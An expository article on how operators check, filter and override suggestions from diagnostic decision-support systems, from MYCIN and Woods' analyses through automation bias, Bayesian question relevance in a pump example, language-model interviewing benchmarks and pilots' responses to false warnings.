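# How human operators evaluate and correct suggestions from automated diagnostic and decision-support systems

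## How an operator and a diagnostic system divide the work

A decision-support system is software that proposes a diagnosis or an action to a person, who decides what to do. Clinicians use these systems to estimate a patient's risk of sepsis, and maintenance crews use them to find out why a machine has stopped. Pilots and power plant operators use similar aids. In each of these settings, the operator is the trained person who uses the system and is responsible for the outcome. An input is anything the operator or a sensor feeds into the system, and a suggestion is the diagnosis or action the system proposes. The operator can accept the suggestion or override it, which means rejecting it and acting on another judgement. An autopilot that corrects an aircraft's heading is not a decision-support system, because it acts without waiting for anyone's approval.

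The usual argument for keeping a person in this position is that they will catch the system's mistakes. Human oversight, in which people monitor a system and can correct, override or stop it, depends on this being true. Whether people catch the mistakes depends a good deal on which tasks the system leaves to them.

### A typical session

MYCIN, a program that Stanford researchers built in the 1970s to advise physicians on infections, is a clear example of this division of work. The *Annotated Typescript of a Sample MYCIN Consultation* records a whole session with the June 1978 version. The session used data from a real patient, a 34-year-old man, but MYCIN played no part in his treatment.

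The physician starts the program and types answers to the 43 numbered questions it presents. Some questions call for a fact from the chart, such as the patient's age or the white cell count in his spinal fluid. Others call for a clinical opinion, such as whether his history is consistent with an ear infection. The physician can answer UNKNOWN, or attach a number from 1 to 10 to show how certain an answer is. The physician can also type WHY to see the rule that prompted a question, or CHANGE to reopen an earlier answer.

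After question 39, the program prints its conclusion that the patient has meningitis and that treatment should cover four kinds of bacteria. It then prompts the physician for the patient's allergies, kidney function and body weight, which affect the choice of drug. It recommends ampicillin and gentamicin, with doses calculated for a 70-kilogram man. The physician asks for the next best choice, removes ampicillin from the list, and gets gentamicin with penicillin instead.

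In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), David Woods reduced a user's encounter with a diagnostic system to a few steps. The user opens the session. The machine controls data gathering and then offers a solution. The user may ask for an explanation, which usually only justifies that solution, and finally accepts or overrides the solution.

### The operator as data gatherer and filter

Woods, who worked at Westinghouse's research centre, examined what job this sequence gives the human. Designers had set out to build a machine expert whose solutions are usually correct. Such a machine still needs somebody to collect data from the world and carry out the decision, but designers rarely automated either task and left both to the user. As Woods described it, the designer then uses the human to connect the machine to its surroundings, instead of connecting the machine to its user.

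The operator is left with two roles. Before the machine makes a suggestion, the operator gathers the data it requests. Afterwards, the operator has to filter the machine's solutions, rejecting the bad ones and accepting the good ones.

If a machine gathers data only by requesting it, the operator has too little control over which facts are considered. Woods cited two designers who suggested winning over reluctant physicians by letting them enter the facts they considered important, even if the program didn't use them. Woods disagreed with this approach. He argued that when experienced people resist a system, the likely cause is a poor fit between their work and the machine's, which extra features will not fix.

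Filtering a system's suggestions is hard, partly because the operator has spent the session answering questions and has not worked through the problem. Woods quoted an account of a program that lays out the wiring of integrated circuits. It leaves the last five wires for the engineer to connect, but the engineer has no idea why the program put anything where it did and has to think the whole layout through again. Many systems also list possible diagnoses with a likelihood beside each, and it is unclear whether the operator should act on the likeliest or on a less likely one that would do more damage if missed. The numbers may also mislead. Woods pointed out that the methods behind them often support only a ranking, while the display can lead the operator to treat a gap between 0.8 and 0.4 as a measured distance.

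Filtering also takes skill, which people keep through practice. An operator who only judges finished diagnoses gets less practice in making them. Woods added that an operator who carries the responsibility may not actually have the authority to reject a diagnosis.

Woods was analysing a hypothetical system, and he left readers to judge how closely real ones resembled it. MYCIN resembles it in most respects, but some differences favour the physician, who can inspect the rules, query a conclusion and amend an answer. During the consultation, however, no listed command lets the physician volunteer a finding that the program has not requested or propose a diagnosis. A COMMENT command forwards remarks to the people in charge of the program. The physician can enter his own treatment and have MYCIN compare it with its recommendation only after the consultation.

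American law now relies on the filter too. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed certain decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device, according to *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a summary by the law firm Covington, gives the criteria. Among other things, the software must make its recommendations to a healthcare professional, and it must be intended at least partly to let that professional review the basis of each one independently, so that the professional does not rely primarily on the software. This covers what professionals must be able to see, but how well they judge it has to be tested by experiment.

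### Three kinds of system

A rule-based expert system works from if-then statements written by specialists. One MYCIN rule applies to patients older than ten days who have bacterial meningitis, no neurosurgery and no organisms visible on the stained sample. If such a patient caught the infection in hospital, the rule counts this as evidence for the bacterium *E. coli* with a strength of 0.75, and for *Klebsiella* with a strength of 0.5. The operator answers the system's questions, and the system shows a ranked conclusion, with the rules behind it on request. The technique is old but still used. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a set of test questions on industrial maintenance, treats detecting faults with expert-written rules as something existing standards already do well.

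Statistical classifiers don't need a conversation with the operator. Developers fit the program to past cases with known outcomes, and it then sorts new cases into a fixed set of classes. The Sepsis ImmunoScore, which the FDA reviewed as a medical device, takes up to 22 predetermined inputs from a patient's electronic record. It returns a risk score and puts the patient into one of four risk categories. A similar program in a factory takes vibration data from a bearing and returns the name of a fault. Nobody has to type anything, which saves labour, but the operator may never have looked at the values behind the score.

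Language models, the newest of the three, are neural networks that developers train on very large amounts of text. They accept almost anything that can be put into words and answer in prose. Kim (2026) writes in *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* that a single request in a plant may contain alarms, condensed sensor readings, another diagnostic tool's output, extracts from the manual and repair history, and the technician's notes. *Retrieval-based and Fine-tuned LLM Approaches for Industrial Asset Health Monitoring* (2026) reports that if a temperature reading drifts, the assistant can suggest likely faults, explain the reasoning in ordinary language and point to maintenance actions. According to the same paper, these models currently work best in control rooms as a backup assistant, and it does not recommend that they run the plant directly.

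Some designers restrict the model more tightly. *DiagFlowBench* (Gil de Avalle, Maruster and colleagues, 2026) describes giving the model a troubleshooting flowchart, in which each box is a step and each arrow is labelled with the observation that permits a move to the next box. The operator reports what he sees in his own words, including abbreviations, and the model gives the next step. This is similar to a MYCIN session, except that the operator can say anything.

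Some systems combine these kinds. In the layout that Kim studies, a classifier reads the sensors, and a language model weighs the classifier's output against the other evidence. The operator reads a single fluent recommendation and may have no easy way to tell whether a mistake in it came from the classifier or the language model.

### Where a suggestion goes wrong

Suppose a pump will not start because a stone is wedged in its impeller, the rotating part that moves the water. Whenever the motor is switched on, it draws too much current, and a protective switch called the overload relay trips and cuts the power. A technician consults a diagnostic system, whose suggestion can go wrong in four places.

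- **A false input.** The system asks whether the shaft turns by hand. The technician feels a little play in the coupling, takes it for movement and answers yes. The system rules out a blockage and suggests a faulty relay. Its reasoning is sound, but the answer it started from is false.
- **A case outside the system's knowledge.** The technician answers correctly that the shaft is stuck. But the developers had clean-water pumps in mind, and their list of faults has no entry for a blocked impeller. The system picks the nearest fault it has, which is again a faulty relay.
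- **A faulty inference.** The list includes blocked impellers and every answer is true. One rule, however, gives far too much weight to the tripped relay, and the system once more suggests replacing it.
- **A correct diagnosis with an unsuitable action.** The system names the blocked impeller and advises running the motor briefly in reverse to throw the stone out. On this pump the impeller screws onto the shaft, and reverse rotation can unscrew it.

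In three of these cases the screen shows the same suggestion, "faulty relay." The technician cannot tell from the suggestion alone whether to recheck an answer, stop using the system for this fault, or distrust one of its rules. To find out, he has to check the pump again or review the session.

The kind of system affects which of these errors is likely and how visible it is. If an input to MYCIN is false, the physician typed it and can look it up by number, whereas a classifier may have drawn a stale laboratory value from the record automatically. Any program that must choose from a closed list has trouble with cases outside its knowledge. One of the bearing classifiers in Kim's study has four classes, so it would still give a bearing with some other defect one of those four labels.

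A flowchart limits a language model in a similar way. Gil de Avalle and colleagues distinguish two errors that a model can make when an operator reports something the chart does not cover. In fabrication, the model names a step that does not exist. In forced mapping, it names a real step from the chart that the operator's report does not support. The model should instead say that the report falls outside the procedure, then ask for clarification or pass the case on. Forced mapping seems harder for an operator to catch, because someone who checks the manual will find the step there, correctly worded, and may take that as confirmation.

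An action can be unsuitable even when the diagnosis is right, as MYCIN's separate questions about allergies and kidneys show. *DiagnosticIQ* draws the same distinction in industry, where choosing a repair depends on scarce experience with the particular equipment even after a rule has detected the fault. An action can also be unsuitable because it answers too narrow a question. Woods cited studies of advisers at a university computing service who asked for a few specific facts, thought the matter over and gave a solution. They usually solved a problem, but often one that was only similar to the user's. In the pump example, the real problem may be a tank that is about to overflow, and the best advice is then to start the standby pump and look for the stone later.

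### Names for the errors people make

A wrong suggestion does no harm until somebody acts on it, so researchers have a second set of terms for the operator's response. Automation bias is the tendency to favour a system's suggestion over contrary evidence. A commission error is acting on a wrong suggestion, as when the technician fits a new relay because the system wrongly recommended it. An omission error is missing a problem because the system did not report it, as when an operator walks past the noise of a worn bearing because the vibration monitor has not sounded an alarm. Over-reliance means accepting suggestions that are wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting suggestions that are right. The first three terms come from the aviation research that Linda Skitka reported to NASA in *Automation*. Over-reliance and under-reliance correspond to what Parasuraman and Riley called the misuse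 and disuse of automation.

Skitka's definition of a commission error covers both following a system's wrong diagnosis without checking it and following it despite contrary evidence. For example, if the system reports a faulty relay when the real problem is a stuck shaft, one technician might replace the relay without trying the shaft, while another might find the shaft stuck and still replace the relay because of the system's diagnosis. A reminder to check would help only the first technician.

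A commission error also does not always show bias. If the available evidence favoured the relay, the technician judged reasonably and was unlucky. Automation bias concerns how someone weighs evidence, so one bad outcome is only a weak sign of it.

Under-reliance gets less attention than over-reliance, though it can make a good system useless. According to Parasuraman and Riley, it is commonly caused by false alarms, which multiply when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. For example, an alarm might catch 99 per cent of faults and go off wrongly in 1 per cent of healthy checks. If one check in a thousand involves a real fault, the alarm will be false about ten times for every time it is right. It is reasonable for an operator to learn to ignore such an alarm, but doing so means missing the real faults it detects.

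The two kinds of error also trade off against each other. An operator can avoid acting on wrong suggestions by rejecting everything, or avoid turning down right ones by accepting everything, but neither is filtering. Woods therefore proposed describing the filter with signal detection theory, which separates how well a person can tell good suggestions from bad ones and how readily they accept suggestions in general.

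## Noticing that the system's questions no longer fit the fault

An operator can notice that a session is going wrong before the system makes its suggestion. Each question hints at which faults are still on the system's list, so an operator who follows the questions closely may realise early that the real fault isn't among them. This works only if the operator is thinking about the fault while answering, and nothing requires that in the usual arrangement, where the operator gathers data for the system.

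### Technicians led by an expert system

Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987), in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, studied technicians troubleshooting equipment with an expert system. The system led the session by asking questions, which the technicians answered.

In *Behind Human Error*, a report for the US Department of Defense, Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994) summarized that study and called this way of working together "very brittle in the face of complicating factors". It works only while the case runs as the designers expected. Their summary doesn't give the number of technicians or sessions, so it is better evidence of how such sessions fail than of how often they do.

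Two of the complications they had in mind also came up with the pump that would not start: a fault missing from the system's list, and a mistake in the program itself. The equipment may also be in an unusual condition, perhaps because an earlier crew left it half dismantled. Or the technician may follow an instruction incorrectly and measure at the wrong terminal. In all of these cases, the next question is likely to be based on a false assumption about the pump. The system's only information about the pump comes from the answers it receives, so only the technician has a chance of spotting the mismatch.

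Whether an operator notices that the questions no longer fit the fault depends a lot on how he uses the system. A passive user carries out each request and reports the result, while an active user also keeps his own diagnosis and compares each question with it. If the relay has just passed a bench test and the system is still asking about it, the active user wants to know why.

This design makes active use difficult. As Woods and colleagues describe it, any problem solving the technician does runs in parallel with the session and has no connection to it, so he does the job twice. Still, a session can recover from a complication only if somebody notices it, and a passive user may keep giving true answers to pointless questions until the system produces a diagnosis.

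An operator who notices the mismatch must still work out what to do about it. Woods and colleagues drew on studies of nuclear power plant operators who used paper instructions in simulated and real accidents. Some operators kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed and called for something else. Others saw correctly that the standard response was inadequate but adapted it badly, for instance by missing a side effect. Adapting the instructions therefore carries its own risk. Although these studies involved paper instructions, Woods and colleagues argued that guidance from an expert system is brittle in the same way when people follow it by rote.

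The prospect of being judged in hindsight also discourages technicians from using the system actively. People will blame a technician for rejecting good advice or following bad advice, and may even blame one who rightly distrusted the system but then failed to find the fault on their own. Answering the system's next question is probably the easiest choice to justify afterwards.

People who can't openly depart from a script may do it quietly. After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979, the managers of one American nuclear plant demanded word-for-word compliance with written procedures, which were incomplete and sometimes contradicted each other. Larry Hirschhorn's study of the plant, which Woods and colleagues retell, found that the workers had developed a covert way of working, which one of them called "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said". Technicians can do the same with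 a question-and-answer system. A technician who already knows that the impeller is clear can type whatever answer stops the questions about it, and the log will then look orderly but contain a measurement that nobody took.

Operators can also see more easily that a step doesn't fit if they know its purpose. In an experiment by Smith and Goodman (1984), also cited in *Behind Human Error*, people assembled an electrical circuit from written instructions. They made more errors with only a list of steps than with added material relating the steps to the circuit's structure and function. A question such as "Does the shaft turn by hand?" is also a step given without its purpose. MYCIN's WHY command could explain the purpose of a question, but only if the physician thought to use it.

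### What makes a question irrelevant

At any moment in a session, several faults remain possible, each with some probability. A question is pointless, in a precise sense, if none of its possible answers would change any of those probabilities.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows when this happens:

P(fault | answer) = P(fault) × P(answer | fault) ÷ P(answer)

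The left side is the probability of the fault once the answer is known. On the right, P(answer | fault) is how often that answer comes up when the fault is present, and P(answer) is how often it comes up overall. If these two are equal, the probability of the fault does not change. A question is therefore irrelevant exactly when each possible answer is equally likely under every remaining fault. All of these probabilities take earlier answers into account, so a question can be useful at the start of a session and irrelevant later.

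Take another pump, whose overload relay trips every time somebody starts the motor. Suppose that three faults could explain this, with the following probabilities:

- a blocked impeller, 50 per cent
- a faulty relay that trips at normal current, 30 per cent
- a short circuit in the motor winding, 20 per cent

A useful question is whether the shaft turns by hand. It always does if the fault is in the relay or the winding. If the impeller is blocked, nine times in ten the technician will report that the shaft is stuck, and one time in ten he will mistake play in the coupling for movement. So if he answers "stuck", the impeller is certainly blocked. If he answers that it turns, the probability of a blocked impeller falls from 50 to 9 per cent, while the probability of a faulty relay rises to 55 per cent and that of a bad winding to 36 per cent.

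Asking whether the relay trips again after a reset doesn't help the technician distinguish the three faults, even though it concerns the main symptom. Suppose each fault would trip the relay again 95 times in 100. If it does trip, the probability of a blocked impeller is 0.5 × 0.95 ÷ 0.95, which is still 0.5, and the probabilities of the other two faults don't change either. The same is true if it doesn't trip. To get this answer, the technician has to walk to the panel, restart the motor and put another overload through it.

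Designers can score questions by how much they reduce uncertainty, which is usually measured as entropy, in bits. One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Entropy is the sum of each fault's probability multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, with the sign reversed. A question's expected information gain is the current entropy minus the average entropy after the answer.

For the pump, the entropy starts at 1.49 bits. It drops to zero if the shaft is stuck, but only to 1.32 bits if the shaft turns, which is the answer 55 per cent of the time. The average entropy after the answer is 0.73 bits, so the question's expected information gain is 0.76 bits. An irrelevant question has an expected gain of zero. Two recent language-model systems, BED-LLM and the medical system MedClarify, choose their questions by expected information gain, according to *LLM-as-an-Investigator*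 (2026).

### A question that only the system needs

Now suppose the technician opened the inspection cover before he started the session and saw that the impeller was clear. That leaves him with two possible faults, the relay at 60 per cent and the winding at 40. The system has no record of what he saw, so its calculation still includes all three.

Another possible question is whether the motor draws more than its rated current. The answer will be yes 95 per cent of the time if the impeller is blocked or a winding is bad, but only 5 per cent of the time if a relay is faulty. How useful each question is now differs between the system and the technician.

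| Question | Gain for the system (bits) | Gain for the technician (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Does the shaft turn by hand? | 0.76 | 0 |
| Does the motor draw more than its rated current? | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Does the relay trip again after a reset? | 0 | 0 |

A system that picks the question with the highest gain will ask about the shaft. The technician would learn nothing from the answer and would rather measure the current. Both choices are reasonable given the information available, but the technician knows that the impeller is clear and the system has no record of it. If he could type in "impeller clear", the system's probabilities would match his and it would ask about the current next. In a MYCIN-style session, he has to wait for a question that this fact happens to answer. Even then, reporting that the shaft turns leaves a 9 per cent probability that the impeller is blocked, which may be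 enough to prompt another question about it.

An operator who finds a question irrelevant therefore hasn't shown that the system is on the wrong track. He may also be mistaken about what he has excluded. If the technician looked at the impeller by torchlight and is 98 per cent sure that it is clear, the shaft question would give him only 0.12 bits of information on average, but the test takes a few seconds and a stuck shaft would overturn his whole diagnosis. A question about a fault is uninformative only if the operator puts the probability of that fault at exactly zero, which few inspections justify.

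A question can also look irrelevant when its purpose is to help interpret the answer to another one. The answer to "When did the pump last run?" may not distinguish between the three faults on its own, but it affects what a warm motor casing means. If the pump ran a minute ago, the casing would be warm anyway. If it has been off for several hours, the warmth needs another explanation. An operator who judges each question separately will see no use in asking when the pump last ran.

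Some questions help to choose an action rather than make a diagnosis. The answer to MYCIN's question about allergies didn't change the probabilities of the bacteria, so the question was irrelevant to the diagnosis by the definition, but leaving it out could have killed a patient. An operator can informally test a question by imagining two possible answers and considering whether either would change the diagnosis, the meaning of a later answer or the operator's next action.

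### When the real fault is not on the list

The same arithmetic shows what happens when the system's list is incomplete. Suppose the pump is fine, but one of the three supply wires to the motor is dead. The motor hums, fails to start, draws too much current through the other two wires and trips the relay. The list still contains only the impeller, the relay and the winding.

The technician reports that the shaft turns and then that the current is too high. The system now puts the probability of a bad winding at 75 per cent. To check this reasonable guess, it asks him to measure the winding's resistance, and the reading is normal. Assume that a bad winding gives a normal reading only 5 per cent of the time, that the other two faults do so 95 per cent of the time, and that the answers are otherwise independent. The system then puts the probability of a blocked impeller at 66 per cent, although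 the technician has just turned the shaft by hand.

This happens because the probabilities of the listed faults have to add up to 100 per cent. When all the faults fit the evidence badly, the one that fits least badly gets the largest share. If the impeller were blocked, the technician must have misjudged the shaft, which happens one time in ten. If the relay were faulty, the current would read high only one time in twenty, and if the winding were bad, the resistance would read normal equally rarely. The figure of 66 per cent doesn't show how poorly even the best explanation fits. Designers could display that as well, but it isn't part of a ranked list of likelihoods.

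The technician notices that the system's questions have returned to a part he had ruled out. I think this is a better warning than one odd question, which may only reflect something he hasn't told the system. The likely explanations are that his earlier answer was false or that the real fault is missing from the system's list of possible faults. He can find out which by trying to turn the shaft again, this time with a wrench and a chalk mark to show whether it moves. If it does, he should stop answering questions about the impeller and check things the system has never asked about, such as the supply.

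### Fitting a caller's story to the questions

An operator on the telephone can't try the shaft and relies on a caller who may not know what a shaft is. In *Expert systems in (inter)action* (2000), Whalen and Vinkhuyzen studied telephone staff who used an expert system to diagnose faults in office machines. Like Woods, they objected to designs that leave the user mainly to enter data and retrieve information. They thought dividing tasks between person and machine was a smaller and easier problem than building tools that allow for the basic differences between how people act and how machines operate.

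Those differences are easy to see in telephone calls, because callers tell a story rather than giving the answers the system accepts. O'Neill, Castellani and colleagues, researchers at Xerox, observed troubleshooters at another call centre who diagnosed large printers and similar devices. The caller usually used the device but often knew little about its technology. The caller and troubleshooter first had to develop the caller's initial report into a description of the problem. The troubleshooter then translated between the caller's words and the terms of the device and the troubleshooting resources.

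Information can be lost when the operator translates a caller's description into answers the system accepts. Suppose a caller says, "I get a black line down the page, but only when I put the stack in the top." The system asks whether there are lines on the copies, and the telephone operator types yes. At this point, the fault is equally likely to be dirt on the narrow strip of glass that the document feeder uses or a scratch on the drum that prints every page. Both cause lines, so the answer doesn't help distinguish them. The detail that the line appears only when the stack goes in the top would have been nearly enough to identify dirt on the glass, but the operator had nowhere to enter it.

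The recorded answer is true, so anyone who reviews the session later will find nothing wrong with it. To notice during the call that information has been lost, the operator has to know that a copier reads stacked pages and single pages through different pieces of glass. A designer may have expected the program to make that kind of knowledge unnecessary.

Better wording can only partly fix this. *Behind Human Error* argues that language always leaves gaps, which listeners fill from what they know about the world and the speaker's purpose. People are also good at noticing and repairing misunderstandings. Trying to close every gap in advance takes more effort than most projects can spare, and the resulting long questions may get in the way in ordinary cases. For the copier, the designer could add questions about the feeder, paper weight and humidity, but most callers would not need them.

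Health services have had similar problems. The British telephone service NHS Direct gave its nurses an expert system called CAS to standardise and control their conversations with callers. *Telephone triage, expert systems and clinical expertise* (Greatbatch, Hanlon and colleagues, 2005) found that practice departed from this aim. Morgan's *Interactional misalignment in the UK NHS111 healthcare telephone triage service* uses recordings of calls to NHS 111, another British line, to study how callers, call handlers and the decision-support system interacted. A review of serious incidents prompted the study by suggesting that communication failures lay behind problems of diagnosis and assessment on the line and may have contributed to harm.

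The same difficulty arises with office software. *Workplace Studies* (Luff, Hindmarsh and Heath, 2000), which also contains the telephone study, discusses "workflow" programs, which set out in advance who does which task and in what order. Early users found them too constraining, even when the programs allowed optional paths, because nobody could foresee every contingency. They worked around the software and dealt with their colleagues by other means. A nurse or technician on a call can similarly ask the caller her own question, provided the organisation lets her.

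### Whether language models ask useful questions

A language model can take in the caller's whole sentence, including the part about the stack, so less information is lost. But its next question may still be a poor one. Recent research treats understanding an answer and choosing the next question as separate abilities. *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2026) argues that a model may reason well from evidence and still be poor at eliciting that evidence from a patient.

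Many tests of medical models don't measure this ability, because they give the model all the facts it needs. *KlinikeBench* (2026) responded to that gap with 333 tasks, written by clinicians, in which the model has to interview a simulated patient and order tests. Patients often don't volunteer relevant history, so a model can get the diagnosis wrong by failing to ask. It can also fail by misreading what it was told, and a tester who scores only the final diagnosis can't tell these failures apart.

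*Format Inertia* (2025) describes a more specific failure in medical pre-consultation, where a model interviews a patient before the doctor does. In long conversations, the model may keep producing correctly formatted questions that no longer bring out anything useful for the diagnosis. The evaluation therefore checks format and content separately. To check content, a second language model reads the conversation so far and judges, true or false, whether the latest question effectively elicits new information necessary for diagnosis. This comes close to the definition above, though it relies on the second model's judgment rather than a calculation.

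*Evaluating the Pre-Consultation Ability of LLMs using Diagnostic Guidelines* (2026) instead scores each question against a diagnostic guideline. The evaluator matches the question to a guideline item or marks it as irrelevant, redundant, or matching none of the items. This catches off-topic questions. But a question that matches the guideline is still irrelevant, in the exact sense, if the answer would be the same for every disease that remains possible.

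The evaluator also knows which disease the patient has and is instructed to withhold credit from questions that stray from it. A question that rules out a dangerous alternative could therefore lose credit, even though it may be the most valuable question of the interview for a physician who doesn't yet know the diagnosis.

BED-LLM and MedClarify try to ask better questions by calculating each question's expected gain, but this works only as well as the probabilities behind it. As the pump with the dead supply wire shows, a correct calculation can still fail to find the fault if the list of possible faults is incomplete. The system in *LLM-as-an-Investigator* instead bases its follow-up questions on disagreements between possible diagnoses and on counterfactual challenges, which test a diagnosis by supposing that things were otherwise.

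Many designers tell the model what they want in the prompt. *ProbMedTOD* (2026), which describes a system for taking patients' histories, prompts the model to decide at each turn whether to ask another question or end the interview. The model may ask only questions that "could materially affect diagnostic reasoning", and one reason for stopping is that more information would be unlikely to change the ranking of the diagnoses. This rule can end the interview while relevant questions remain, because an answer can shift the probabilities a good deal without changing their order. If the leading diagnosis falls from 90 per cent to 55, it still ranks first, but a careful doctor might now order another test.

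The same prompt requires at least 5 questions and allows at most 60. The minimum keeps the model from jumping to a conclusion after one answer, but it can also force irrelevant questions. On the three-fault pump, a stuck shaft would settle the diagnosis, and every further question about the cause would add no information. One answer seldom settles a medical case, so the minimum probably does little harm there. In a maintenance tool, the same minimum might annoy many technicians.

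*ProbMedTOD* and *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough* also forbid the model to repeat a question, and *ProbMedTOD* bans rewordings too. Asking again can be useful, though the rule is understandable because repetition is the most obvious sign that a model has lost track of the problem. On the pump, after the technician has reported that the shaft turns, a second check would still provide 0.37 bits of information if his chance of misjudging it is the same as before and independent of the first check. That is about half as much as the original question provided. A strict ban on repetition prevents the system from rechecking a doubtful input, so the operator has to think of doing it.

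The value of a question also depends on who answers it. *Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026), which concerns first interviews in psychiatry, points out that a question that works with a forthcoming patient may be much less useful with a guarded one. If a patient answers "no" to every question about his mood, whatever his condition, his answers are the same under every diagnosis, so by the definition those questions are irrelevant for him. A nurse in the room may see that he is holding back and try something else.

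The clinicians who advised on that project wanted the system to choose only from a vetted set of real interview questions. A model that writes its own questions might sometimes gather more information, but it might also ask something unsafe, inappropriate or misleading. The restriction is a sensible precaution with vulnerable patients, but it creates the same problem that Roth and colleagues' technicians faced, because a fixed set of questions can't adapt to a case that its designers didn't foresee.

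How often a language model asks useless questions doesn't show how well professionals notice them. The judge in *Format Inertia* and the patient in *KlinikeBench* are both models, so neither paper's scores show what a clinician following the conversation would have noticed. Useless questions are probably harder to notice than they were with older systems. MYCIN numbered its questions and kept to fixed wording, which made a repeated topic easy to see. A language model can return to a topic in new words, after politely acknowledging the last answer, and the exchange will still read like a competent interview. In *Strong Reasoning Isn't Enough*, the questioning model identifies what information is missing before each question and justifies what it asks next. An operator who could read that explanation would at least know which fault the question was about, and could say that he had already checked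 for it.

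## Checking a suggestion against physical evidence

Once the system has made a suggestion, the operator can check it by inspecting the machine. This can reveal a false input or a fault missing from the system's list, because the machine's condition doesn't depend on what anyone typed. But a check helps only if its result could contradict the suggestion and the operator takes that result in. In experiments, trained people have failed to make such checks and failed to take in the results, including some who could say exactly what they should have checked.

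### The four steps of a check

Suppose the system suggests that the overload relay is faulty in the earlier example of the pump that trips at every start. The technician first works out what he should find if that is true. If the relay is tripping too early, the motor should be drawing a normal current when it trips. He can go wrong here by expecting something that doesn't follow from the diagnosis. If he thinks a faulty relay must look burnt, he will conclude that a clean one is working properly, although a relay that trips too early can look perfect.

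A technician needs a test that would give a different result if the suggestion were false. If the suggested fault is a bad relay, restarting the motor to see whether the relay trips again doesn't test the suggestion, because a jammed impeller would trip it too. Measuring the motor current distinguishes the two faults. Technicians can easily choose the useless test because they have only one diagnosis in front of them and must make an effort to think what another fault would do.

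Then he measures the current with a clamp meter, a tool with jaws that close around a wire. The jaws have to go around only one of the motor's three supply wires. If he closes them around the whole cable, the currents in the three wires cancel out and the meter shows almost nothing, even if the motor is badly overloaded. He may take that reading as proof that the current isn't too high.

Finally, the technician has to interpret the reading. Say the motor's rated current is 12 amps and the meter shows 70. This could mean an overload, but a healthy motor also draws several times its rated current briefly while it gets up to speed. The reading is evidence against the faulty relay diagnosis only if it stays high. A technician who already believes the relay is faulty may attribute the 70 amps to the starting surge and stop watching the meter.

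Other equipment can also affect what a reading means. Woods (1994), in *Observations from Studying Cognitive Systems in Context*, noted that when people monitoring a process see an anomaly, they often first check what other people and machines have been doing to the process. A normal motor current, for example, may mean only that an automatic controller has already slowed the pump. Woods named poor feedback about what automated systems are doing as an important cause of such surprises.

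### What an independent instrument adds

Bayes' rule also shows how far the result of a check should change the operator's mind. For this purpose, its odds form is easier to use:

odds after the check = odds before the check × P(result | suggestion right) ÷ P(result | suggestion wrong)

The odds are the probability that the suggestion is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so a probability of 60 per cent means odds of 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5. The second part of the formula, which divides one probability by the other, is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, the check leaves the odds unchanged.

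A diagnostic system might read a motor's current itself, from a sensor in the electrical panel. When the reading is high, the system suggests that the motor is overloaded and should be shut down. The technician might know from experience that such suggestions are right 60 per cent of the time, and that the rest of the time the current is normal and the system has received a false value.

He could walk to the motor and check it with his clamp meter. Suppose the meter reads high on 95 per cent of overloaded motors and 5 per cent of normal ones, regardless of the panel sensor. A high reading then has a likelihood ratio of 95 ÷ 5, or 19. It raises the odds of an overload from 1.5 to 28.5, which is a probability of 97 per cent. A normal reading has a ratio of 5 ÷ 95 and lowers the probability of an overload to 7 per cent.

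Or he could stay in the control room and look at a display that takes its value from the same panel sensor. If the motor is overloaded, the display will read high. But it will probably read high even if the suggestion is wrong, because a bad sensor sends the same false value to the display and the system. If a bad sensor causes 95 per cent of the wrong suggestions, and the other 5 per cent occur because a correct sensor value was corrupted on the way to the system, the likelihood ratio of a high reading is 100 ÷ 95, or 1.05.

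| Check with a high reading | Chance of it if the suggestion is right | Chance of it if the suggestion is wrong | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the suggestion is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp meter | 95% | 5% | 19 | 97% |
| Display with the same sensor | 100% | 95% | 1.05 | 61% |

A normal reading on the display would expose the corrupted value, but a reading that agrees with the system rules out only that rare error. A technician who trusts the display as much as the clamp meter will feel 97 per cent sure when he should be 61 per cent sure. He may feel surer still if the trend graph and alarm log also agree, although they only repeat the same sensor's value.

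An independent check tests a suggestion with evidence that the system did not use and that does not share its sources of error. A second instrument does not always provide such evidence. For example, two temperature probes next to the same steam pipe may both read high when the bearing they monitor is cool.

Sometimes operators can't inspect the machine directly. A pilot can't open up an engine in flight, for example, and has to compare instruments. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier distinguishes coherence, meaning that the indications agree with each other, from correspondence, meaning that they agree with the physical world. She argues that in high-technology settings such as cockpits, operators can use coherence to achieve correspondence, but that this takes analysis more than intuition. As with the pump's display, part of that analysis is finding out which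 indications come from the same source.

### Pilots and a false engine-fire warning

In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of "glass cockpit" aircraft, in which screens have replaced most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated flights where they could make omission and commission errors. In one event, EICAS, the system that displays engine data and warnings to the crew, showed a false message indicating an engine fire.

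According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), virtually all the pilots in a trial shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterward, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. They thought it would be safer to leave the engine running unless there were other signs of fire.

The pilots therefore knew how to check for a fire, but didn't act on what they knew. Caution doesn't explain their behaviour very well. Acting on weak evidence can be sensible when waiting is dangerous, and a real engine fire is very dangerous, but the pilots judged that shutting down was the riskier choice in this case.

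Aviation Today also describes an experiment by other researchers in which 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews with auto-sensing equipment. One possible reason is that a paper checklist makes the pilot look at each item, which auto-sensing equipment does not require.

Pilots may also follow an aid when physical evidence from the aircraft contradicts it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study by Sarter and Schroeder of pilots dealing with ice on the wings or the tailplane. One aid identified where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids helped when they were accurate, but when they were inaccurate, the pilots did worse than with no aid, mainly because they followed the advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted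 it. The harm was greater with the aid that recommended an action.

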